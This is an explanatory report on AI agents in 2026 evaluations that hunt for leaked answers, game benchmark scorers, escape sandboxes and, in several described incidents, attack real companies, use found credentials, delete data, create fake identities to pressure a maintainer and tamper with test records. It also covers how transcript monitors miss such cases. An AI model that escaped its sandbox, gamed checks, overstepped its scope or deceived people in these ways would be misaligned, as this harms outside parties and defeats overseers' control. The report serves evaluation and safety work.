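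Removing the version history is often not enough, because a project can contain other copies of the same code. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, reports that models recovered answers from Git history, leftover build files and duplicate source folders. The team removed all of these, along with installed copies of the project. Poolside, a company that develops coding models, describes a similar sequence in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. After Poolside cleaned up the local copy of a project, agents found the original on GitHub.

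### Searches that found nothing

Agents may search for an existing solution even after the designers have removed every copy. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models three attempts at each of 20 tasks from three large software projects, with no later version history and no network access. Eight models searched for the existing fix on at least some tasks. Some also searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. The models found nothing, and their searches were concentrated on the harder tasks.

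Gui's most serious category covers searches outside the project. In the experiment these searches reached only the sandbox, but Gui points out that on a programmer's computer they would extend to other projects and to credentials. An agent searching for a software fix could therefore find a password it was not looking for.

Some of the searches Gui counted may not have been attempts to find the answer. A programmer might also inspect the installed software to understand a fault, and Gui accepts this explanation for one task. The study lists the kinds of search each model made on each task, but not the share of runs affected.

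The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, made only one recorded search, on the task where Gui considers such searches ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But in Cursor's audit, Opus 4.8 retrieved most of its successful answers. Among other differences, Gui's agents could only read the project and propose a plan, while Cursor's had a working internet connection. Jain also found that attempts increased when a model was instructed to keep working without stopping. Opus 4.8's good behaviour in 60 runs of one kind is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

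Gui believes that models learned this habit in training, from tasks that leaked their answers. This is plausible, since *Maco-RL* reports that models earned rewards this way during training. Gui's experiment did not vary the training, though, so it can't confirm the explanation.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA tested in *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) whether an instruction could change how often agents attempt shortcuts. With ordinary instructions on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, three open-weight models attempted a shortcut in 61% to 90% of runs. Cutting off the network hardly changed this. When the researchers told the agents to build their own solution from the project provided, the rate fell to between 9% and 14%.

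Those rates are high partly because Ludwig and colleagues also count writing code from a remembered solution, which Gui considers honest work. The instruction still has a large effect, which suggests that much of this behaviour depends on what the models treat as permitted, and that capability tests with vague rules will tend to encourage it. Following such an instruction nine times out of ten is a big improvement for a benchmark, but the shop owner could not rely on it to protect a key.

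### SandboxBench and SandboxEscapeBench

*SandboxBench* directly tests an agent's ability to find hidden data, which most of these tests reveal only by accident. It is part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. Four of *SandboxBench*'s 15 challenges require an agent to find planted credentials, with one challenge each for environment variables, files, databases and cloud metadata (information that a cloud provider makes available to programs on a rented computer, sometimes including temporary credentials). To pass, the agent has to include at least two of the planted secrets in its output.

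The published results for these four challenges cover one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed three. It failed the cloud metadata challenge because the test environment had no simulated metadata service. The model had full administrator rights, and its instructions hinted at techniques and locations. A harder setting gives the model only the objective, but the developers have not yet published results for it. The three passes therefore show that the model could follow hints to a credential, but not whether it would have found one without them.

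*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, which has 18 capture-the-flag tasks. In each, an agent has to break out of a container that sits inside a second, stronger sandbox. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half of its attempts. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview, with a larger computing budget, solved every task at least once in five attempts. There appear to be no published results for models released in the second half of 2026.

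### Reading the transcripts

Somebody has to read the transcript to find out how an agent got a flag or a fix. Marchand and colleagues discovered four unplanned ways to get the flag while developing SandboxEscapeBench. They closed these routes and check the transcripts of successful escapes for new ones.

Simple searches of the text are a poor substitute for reading it. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that found where the flag first appeared and searched the command that produced it for keywords. It marked 28% of the flags obtained through a verified exploit and 29% of those obtained without one, so it was almost useless. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what came before it.

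Reading every transcript takes a great deal of time. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts and notes that many run to the equivalent of dozens of pages.

Reading a sample of transcripts can easily miss unplanned solutions when they are rare. If they occur in 0.3% of runs, as CAISI found on Cybench, a random sample of 100 transcripts has about a 26% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). A 95% chance would require about 1,000 transcripts.

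Evaluators therefore use language models as first readers, and some have compared the models' judgements with those of people:

| Study | Runs examined | First reader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and colleagues | About 14,900 (from the study's design) | Majority of three models | 87.8% on attempts, 82.3% on successes |
| Milner and colleagues | 1,435 | Two models, separately | 93.5% on verified exploits, 86.7% on flags without one |
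| Jain | 731 | One model | Not reported |

Milner and colleagues based their comparison on a sample of 92 runs, and Ludwig and colleagues based theirs on one of their three models. People can also misread a long transcript, so agreement with them doesn't guarantee accuracy. AISI tested its monitor against cheating attempts that people had already identified, but its article doesn't give the share that the monitor missed.

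Even a fairly accurate reader produces many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a reader catches 90% of unplanned solutions and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If 0.3% of 10,000 runs contained unplanned solutions, it would flag 27 of those 30 runs, along with about 499 honest ones. People could check the 526 flagged transcripts in reasonable time, but they would not see the three unplanned solutions that the reader missed. Human checking therefore made CAISI's reported successes more reliable but left its rates as lower bounds.

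CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes ways to improve the first reading. CAISI's reader models raised false alarms on CTF challenges, where authors hide flags in many different ways, but became significantly more reliable when given the planned solution. CAISI also combines the judgements of several models. It began with readers that marked too many cases, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but can't recover a missed case.

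Asking the agent what it did is less reliable, because AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat. AISI says people review the transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results.

In a smaller study, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried to extract flags from other models. The flag it was seeking was also in a folder on its own system, with a note forbidding every agent to open the folder. A researcher reviewed the transcripts of every session and found that the agent had not used the folder for any of the flags it captured. The same DeepSeek model was among those that searched beyond the project in Gui's experiment, where no note marked the answer as off limits.

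## Evaluations in 2026 that reached real systems

An agent that leaves the planned route in a capture-the-flag test usually finds only another copy of the flag. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each learned that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against people or companies with no connection to the test. All three had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop a model from carrying out attacks, to measure everything the models could do. The agents also had instructions to break into something. Both conditions are unusual, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often an agent would attack anyone during office work. They are better evidence of what an agent may reach when it has a hard task, many hours and a connection to the outside.

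### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The incident happened during routine internal tests of an unreleased OpenAI research model's hacking ability. The tests also included another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. The tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find and exploit software flaws.

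Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a program that stored software packages for the test environment, and used it to reach the internet. They also communicated through an unsanctioned message board. A summary of the later investigation, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages there.

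The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and reached the computers that run its live service. OpenAI counted about 17,600 actions during the intrusion, which Hugging Face says lasted five days. Hugging Face later replaced credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and closed two routes the agents had used to run their own code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Companies replace credentials that intruders copied or might have copied, so this step alone doesn't show which ones the agents held or used. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

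The best evidence of why the agents did this is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack seem to have been trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks, not to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026) explains, in a summary with the same title, that within four hours agents had found a cheat that worked throughout the benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

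An agent that already has a way to cheat may find the program that marks the answers more useful than the answer key. A designer who worries about cheating will probably lock away the key, but the marking program looks less sensitive.

At least one agent refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. Agents also tried to interfere with the records of the test, so any account of their motives is less certain than that the intrusion happened. OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

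Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion, contained it and made it public. OpenAI then investigated and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face followed with a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) covered on 29 July. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's, but still left some details undisclosed, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

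In a separate incident on 19 July, five agents used the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so its findings on motive don't extend to these agents. But the code they retrieved is the kind of information that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have been looking for.

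### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's incidents all began as capture-the-flag exercises in test environments from Irregular. Agents had already searched for passwords in that company's simulated office network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described each exercise as a simulation without internet access. The instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

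The internet connection was open, although any limit on where the models could search depended on its being closed. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew the connection was open until July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a longer analysis from September, describes what four models did in seven runs, each involving about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

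The earliest case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to stop, but a mistake in Anthropic's scaffold prevented the stop command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts it explored and came across a machine belonging to an unrelated party. A password in a file on that machine gave the model administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to get into and read one person's private information. The session ended when the model used up its budget.

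Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in the chat application of a fictional company. It failed for most of the session, then found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. The same thing happened in four runs. The model obtained credentials for the company's application and infrastructure, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. In its reasoning, the model described the website as real, but also as part of the exercise.

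Claude Mythos 5 found credentials inside its exercise that gave it access to the real internet. It tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package in a public software registry, and spent most of the session getting an account there. To pay for a phone number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. After it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages in sandboxes. One of these systems leaked its own credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The registry removed the package within an hour, and the model was preparing another package when its time ran out.

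The last case involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets, used passwords and access tokens to break into one company's systems, downloaded files and left behind a script for controlling a machine remotely. Then it recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the session from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

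Anthropic found these incidents by searching old transcripts. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Within a day, it had found three of the incidents. When Anthropic notified the affected organisations, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. The search relied on an agent, however, and missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found the missed transcripts, which included the Opus 4.6 case, in August while collecting material for METR.

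Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training and from tests unrelated to security. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to read. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but the search could have missed cases. A scan that caught only 80% of such incidents would still find all four known ones about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), assuming it caught or missed each independently. Anthropic's statement also does not give the number of milder cases.

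Similar mistakes occurred elsewhere, including in OpenAI's misconfigured capture-the-flag runs. Irregular has defended this kind of testing in a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. It argues that more capable models need more carefully controlled test environments, and that the problems these tests uncover show why rigorous testing is necessary. Irregular planned to publish a white paper after further evaluation.

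### The UK institute's test

UK AISI wanted to compare two simulated company networks, one of them new, so it asked agents to find a protected piece of data in them. It ran seven models a total of 122 times and deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that nobody told the agents not to use the connection for other purposes or not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to wrongly believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

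The institute had assumed that models with safety training would not need such instructions. It was wrong in 10 of the 122 runs, in which agents took 19 separate unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

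Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the change. Agents also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

The agents were trying to obtain access more than using credentials they had found. But one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts, so the runs were not fully independent. The 21% for Mythos 5 may therefore overstate how often it would begin such behaviour without help from an earlier run.

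An alert about unusual network traffic revealed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. By the start of October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and resumed most of its evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

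The institute also investigated whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistook real people for characters in the exercise. During the test, the model had called them "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the session from just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a scaffold periodically replaces the conversation so far with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another system simulated the results of its commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

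Mythos 5 kept attacking however much evidence the researchers added, and with 16 edits in place it attacked in every sample. When they interrupted it to ask about the maintainer, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope once about four edits were in place. When they added a section stating that it must not attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples, though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The ban appeared in a summary that also contained the model's own plan to attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would normally come in the user's or developer's instructions.

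Other models had the same inconsistency. Six of the seven that the researchers compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. In addition, the models other than Mythos 5 were continuing from a summary of its work, so they started with its plan.

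Claude Opus 5.5, the model that did best, did not attack in these replays. The researchers suspect this is partly because it more often considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident on the same day and called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty," according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both organisations found that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether this was due to better training or better recognition of tests. If recognition of tests is the main reason, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

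### A new flaw, an open connection or a usable credential

In these incidents, getting out of the test environment took a very different amount of skill from getting into somebody else's computer.

| Incident | How agents reached the internet | Did the operator intend this? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A previously unknown software flaw | No | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
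| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | A connection left open by mistake, and credentials found in the exercise | No | Search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic, the other three | A connection left open by mistake | No | Search of old transcripts |
| UK institute | Access that the institute had granted | Yes | Alert about network traffic |

Only OpenAI's agents had to discover a previously unknown flaw to get out. Anthropic drew the same contrast in July, when it described the Claude models' route as an open path. The contrast is slightly weaker for Mythos 5, which first had to find a credential in the exercise, according to Anthropic's September analysis, but finding and using a credential takes much less skill than discovering a new flaw.

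The Claude models also got into the other organisations' systems easily. Anthropic said in its July report that they had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and entry points that required no login. Mythos 5 entered the security company's database with a credential that the company's software had leaked. The early version of Opus 4.6 needed only a password in a readable file, much as in the PocketOS case. The models didn't need to find a new flaw, so these cases don't show that they couldn't have found one.

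These routes call for different precautions. Before a test, an operator can check for an open connection by trying to reach the internet from every machine involved. Anthropic lists this check among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. Nobody can check for an unknown flaw this way, so the operator has to limit how much software the agent can reach and watch for unusual activity. If a test needs the internet, the operator can restrict the connection to particular sites.

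An exclusion list would have done little to protect the credentials that agents took from strangers, because the operators could not have listed a password file on a computer they didn't know the agents could reach.

### Misconfigured tests and the models' conduct

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This view has good support. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, and the task in a capture-the-flag exercise is to attack systems. Test networks often contain realistic details, so a convincing company website doesn't prove that the company exists. Anthropic also thought that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope.

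By September, Anthropic had conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on the basis of Claude's statements. It now considers the models' behaviour reckless and their reasoning biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

Its strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result from the session in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly identified a sign that a system was real in only about 1% of its actions. It could apparently recognise the real internet, but rarely did so once its plan depended on the internet being fake.

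Anthropic also replayed parts of the session with altered evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, signs of a real system raised how often it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% of replays to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

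Reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a session lasting many hours might therefore have little effect by the end, although Anthropic tested only short gaps.

The other models responded better to changes an operator could make. In replays, Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a firmer note in the user's turn reduced it to zero. When its instructions offered a way to stop without penalty, the internal research model always abandoned its task within four turns of losing its target. These replays support both explanations. Clearer instructions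 and a working stop command would probably have prevented much of the harm, but Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it recognised as real without checking whether anyone had authorised the attack.

Language models graded most of these replays, and Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the individual rates. The replays begin partway through sessions, sometimes after the model had already done harm, which may make further harm more likely.

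The UK incident is harder to blame on the operator alone. AISI made mistakes, but it gave the agents internet access on purpose and did not tell them they were offline. Some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Mythos 5 acted this way in a much larger share of its runs than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the choice of model mattered as well as the test's design. But the misconfigured instructions affected only some runs, and they could explain part of the difference if they were spread unevenly across the models.

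Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also says that the filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it analysed in depth. It could not find a single cause in its training, but reports that biased reasoning has generally declined in later models.

In a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this experiment, that their environment was a simulation. A model could write this because it had recognised the test or because it was making an excuse, so it is hard to know how worrying the 30% is.

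## Measuring whether agents use what they find outside their limits

Anthropic built an evaluation called Siren to measure how often an agent doing routine work would leave its sandbox or use a password it found outside. The July 2026 incidents don't show this. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before releasing them (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*).

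Siren measures an agent's propensity to leave its sandbox when nobody has told it to, using a weakness that the developers put there on purpose. SandboxEscapeBench tests whether an agent can break out of a container when researchers tell it to.

### How Siren works

The developers built 26 weakened sandboxes using several common kinds of isolation, including containers and virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside a real one). In each scenario, the agent gets a routine job in software development or running computer systems. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that a credential, a file or a service resembling the internet sits just outside the sandbox and would make the job easier.

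The instructions never ask the agent to leave the sandbox or permit it to use anything outside. Some include what the developers call "tempters", such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Combining these elements produced more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same test. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that each weakened sandbox runs inside a stronger one, which keeps escaped agents away from real systems.

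In a scenario based on the shop, the owner might ask an agent to change the opening hours from inside a sandbox that doesn't contain the publishing key. The key would be in a folder outside the sandbox, which the agent could open because of a mistake in the sandbox's settings. The owner would not mention the folder, but might say that the new hours had to be online by noon.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 without the safeguards it adds to its products, so the results describe the models and not the products. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, so the results are still relevant to people who use Fable 5.2.

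### Reaching outside, use and misaligned use

An agent reaches outside when it accesses, or tries to access, something beyond the sandbox. Use means doing something with what the agent found there. Use is misaligned when the agent had no reasonable belief that it was permitted. An agent has to reach outside before it can use anything, so each measure covers a smaller group of cases than the one before it.

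If the shop's agent opened the outside folder, it would have reached outside its limits, even if it then closed the folder and told the owner about the mistake. If it published the page with the key, that would count as use. Whether the use was misaligned would depend on the owner's instructions. The agent would have had some reason to think it could use the key if the owner had written "use whatever you need on this computer", but not if the owner had only asked for new opening hours.

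A record of an agent's commands can usually show whether it opened a folder. Identifying misaligned use requires a grader to interpret what the agent could reasonably believe, so the rate of misaligned use depends more on the grader than the rate of reaching outside the limits does.

A model with a low rate of misaligned use could still expose many credentials, since merely displaying a key can leave copies of it.

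### Results for the six models

The newer models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their use of what they found was rarely misaligned:

| Model | Reached outside | Misaligned use | Share of reaching runs that ended in misaligned use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | At least 25.8% | 25.8% | At least 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | At least 12.7% | 12.7% | At least 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 21–32% | 0.6–1.6% | About 2–8% |

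O’Rahilly and Kaviani put the recent models' rate of reaching outside their limits at a fifth to a third, which matches the range in the table. The rates of misaligned use come from news coverage. Faisal and 杨 agree on all of them, and Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, gives the same figures for Mythos 5 and the newer models. The journalists presumably all worked from Anthropic's results, so their agreement suggests that they copied the figures accurately but doesn't independently confirm them.

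The last column is calculated from those figures by dividing the rate of misaligned use by the rate of reaching. For the newer models, the lower end of the range uses the lowest rate of misaligned use and the highest rate of reaching (0.6 ÷ 32), and the upper end uses the highest rate of misaligned use and the lowest rate of reaching (1.6 ÷ 21). Each model's true share lies somewhere in that range.

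The news reports don't give rates of reaching outside for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but we can still calculate the minimum share of Mythos 5's outside-reaching runs that ended in misaligned use. Mythos 5 misused something in 25.8% of scenarios, so it must have reached outside in at least that many. Even if it had reached outside in every scenario, the share would be 25.8%, more than three times the highest possible share for the newer models. If it reached outside in 40% of scenarios, the share would be about 65%.

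The newer models therefore behaved much better once they were outside the sandbox. The figures don't show whether they also left it less often than the older models.

The differences among the newer models are small. In 1,700 scenarios, 0.6% is about 10 cases and 1.6% is about 27, compared with about 440 for Mythos 5. Many scenarios share a sandbox, so a single weakness that one model happens to find could account for several cases. Choosing between the newer models on this basis would be unwise.

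These rates also don't measure how often the models misbehave in real work, because the developers built every scenario to contain a way out and something useful beyond it. Most ordinary tasks presumably have neither. Anthropic itself warns against reading the results as real-world probabilities, according to 杨.

### The figures in the Mythos 5.2 system card

Two weeks before Anthropic published the Siren results, its system card for Mythos 5.2 reported different figures from a similar test. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Faisal also gives a figure of 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and describes the test as a separate evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios.

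The system card's figures cover all use, including use the agent had reason to think was permitted. This helps explain why they are higher than Siren's rates of misaligned use, and means the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 does not contradict a rate of 1.6% or less in Siren. The 3.1% is also much lower than the 21% to 32% for reaching outside the sandbox, because an agent can open something there without using it.

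The two evaluations may be closely related, since both count what models do with material outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. If their scenarios were similar enough to compare, about two-thirds of Mythos 5's uses of that material would have been misaligned (25.8 ÷ 39), as would between about a fifth and a half of Mythos 5.2's. If the scenarios differed, these shares are only rough indications.

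Both evaluations found a large difference between Mythos 5 and the newer models. This makes it less likely that the improvement depends on the exact wording of one set of scenarios. Something common to both tests could still explain it, such as the newer models having learned to recognise this kind of test.

### Instructions that made reaching outside more likely

Deadlines and warnings about cost had surprisingly little effect on how often agents reached outside their limits. When the developers removed them, the rate changed by at most 6 percentage points.

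The model's behavior depended much more on two other kinds of instruction, those that gave it broad authority over its machine and those that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked. Faisal reports that removing such instructions lowered the rate of reaching outside the limits by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

That reduction is about as large as the newer models' entire average rate. It is probably the difference between the rates in scenarios with and without the text. If so, the models reached outside their limits far more often than average when the text was present.

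A model might reasonably treat these instructions as relevant to what it is allowed to do. "You have full control of this machine" could sound like permission to look anywhere on it, and an agent told to search thoroughly has a reason to keep going after searching the obvious places. Some of the reaching in Siren may therefore reflect unclear instructions more than a willingness to ignore limits. This fits Anthropic's description of Claude models that "helpfully" escaped a sandbox.

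People can also easily write such wording without thinking about sandboxes. The shop owner might tell the agent to "check everywhere" for the old opening hours, meaning every page of the website. An agent that can open other folders might take this to include them.

### Stating the sandbox's rules

Anthropic added a description of the sandbox to the models' standing instructions. The description named the kind of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundary, including "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". This made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox.

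For the newer models, the rate fell to about 2% or less, 杨 reports. The smallest reduction, 68%, would have left even the most cautious of them at nearly 7%, so it must belong to Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. The rules were therefore apparently least effective on at least one of the models that most needed them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written after the July incidents, advises people who run cybersecurity tests to write boundaries as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. If somebody has left a connection open by mistake, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the claim "You do not have internet access" is false, and an agent that discovers this has to decide how to interpret the discrepancy.

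The distinction is especially useful for unanticipated paths, because a designer who wrongly believes a path is closed tends to write the false version. The shop owner could tell the agent to stay inside the website's folder without knowing whether the sandbox works.

Siren's results don't show how long the effect of such rules lasts. In Anthropic's replays of the July incidents, the effect of a reminder about scope faded within a few turns.

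### Reporting weaknesses and checking actions

An agent that finds a hole in its sandbox may have no obvious choice except to go through it or give up on the task. Anthropic gave the models tools for reporting and viewing weaknesses in the sandbox, which lowered the rate of reaching outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. Unlike with an instruction to stay inside, designers also learn from the reports about paths they didn't know existed.

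The 33-point reduction is slightly larger than the highest average rate among the newer models, so it probably came from Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. If so, at least one of them reached outside its limits in at least about a third of scenarios.

Anthropic also tested auto mode, a classifier that checks an agent's actions before they run. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of the cases of misaligned use in offline replays of finished sessions. If it had blocked only 96% of Mythos 5's cases, misaligned use would have fallen from 25.8% of scenarios to about 1%.

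A replay can't show what the agent would have tried next, and a second attempt might be harder for the classifier to recognise. The blocking rate also doesn't measure how much legitimate work the classifier would stop, so a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%.

With the rules, the reporting tools and auto mode together, the six models reached outside their limits in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five of them and to 0.1%, or about two scenarios, in Mythos 5. If the runs were independent, zero cases in 1,700 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.18% at the 95% level (3 ÷ 1,700). Because many scenarios share a sandbox, the uncertainty is somewhat greater.

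Siren's developers deliberately weakened every sandbox in the test, so the results show how much clear rules help when a sandbox fails. They can't support Faisal's conclusion that such rules "do more than any wall", because the test included no sound sandbox for comparison. According to 杨, Anthropic says the measures are no substitute for configuring sandboxes properly and fixing their flaws.

### Rates from monitoring and training

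Anthropic also monitors its models outside Siren and reports far lower rates there. For Mythos 5.1, it reports unwanted actions, some involving disabled checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model response, so one agent session can contain dozens. These actions were attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue a separate goal of the model's own.

The monitoring rate is below 0.01%, or one in 10,000 responses, while the same model misused outside material in about one in eight of Siren's scenarios. Both rates can be accurate because the monitoring rate covers a different set of actions and is calculated over all responses, including those from sessions where the agent had everything it needed.

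A rough conversion illustrates how much the denominator matters. If no session contains more than one unwanted action, then:

rate when there is an opportunity = (rate per completion × completions per session) ÷ share of sessions with an opportunity

A tiny monitoring rate is compatible with a strong tendency to take the chances that arise. Suppose, for illustration, that a session has 50 completions and that one session in 100 offers both a way out and something useful outside. A rate of 0.01% per completion is then 0.5% per session, or 50% of the sessions with an opportunity. If every session offered an opportunity, the same monitoring rate would amount to only 0.5% of the sessions with one.

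Monitoring ordinary work is also likely to miss more cases than Siren does. Siren's developers know where they put the credential and can check whether the agent touched it, while someone monitoring ordinary work has to recognise a problem without knowing in advance what it will look like.

Individual reports help show that the behaviour isn't limited to Siren, though they don't measure how often it happens. During outside testing, one of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. In August, Anthropic searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. It found no agent that had broken through its sandbox software to reach outside resources, but it found agents exploiting mistakes in how staff had configured sandboxes. None of these cases compromised an outside system.

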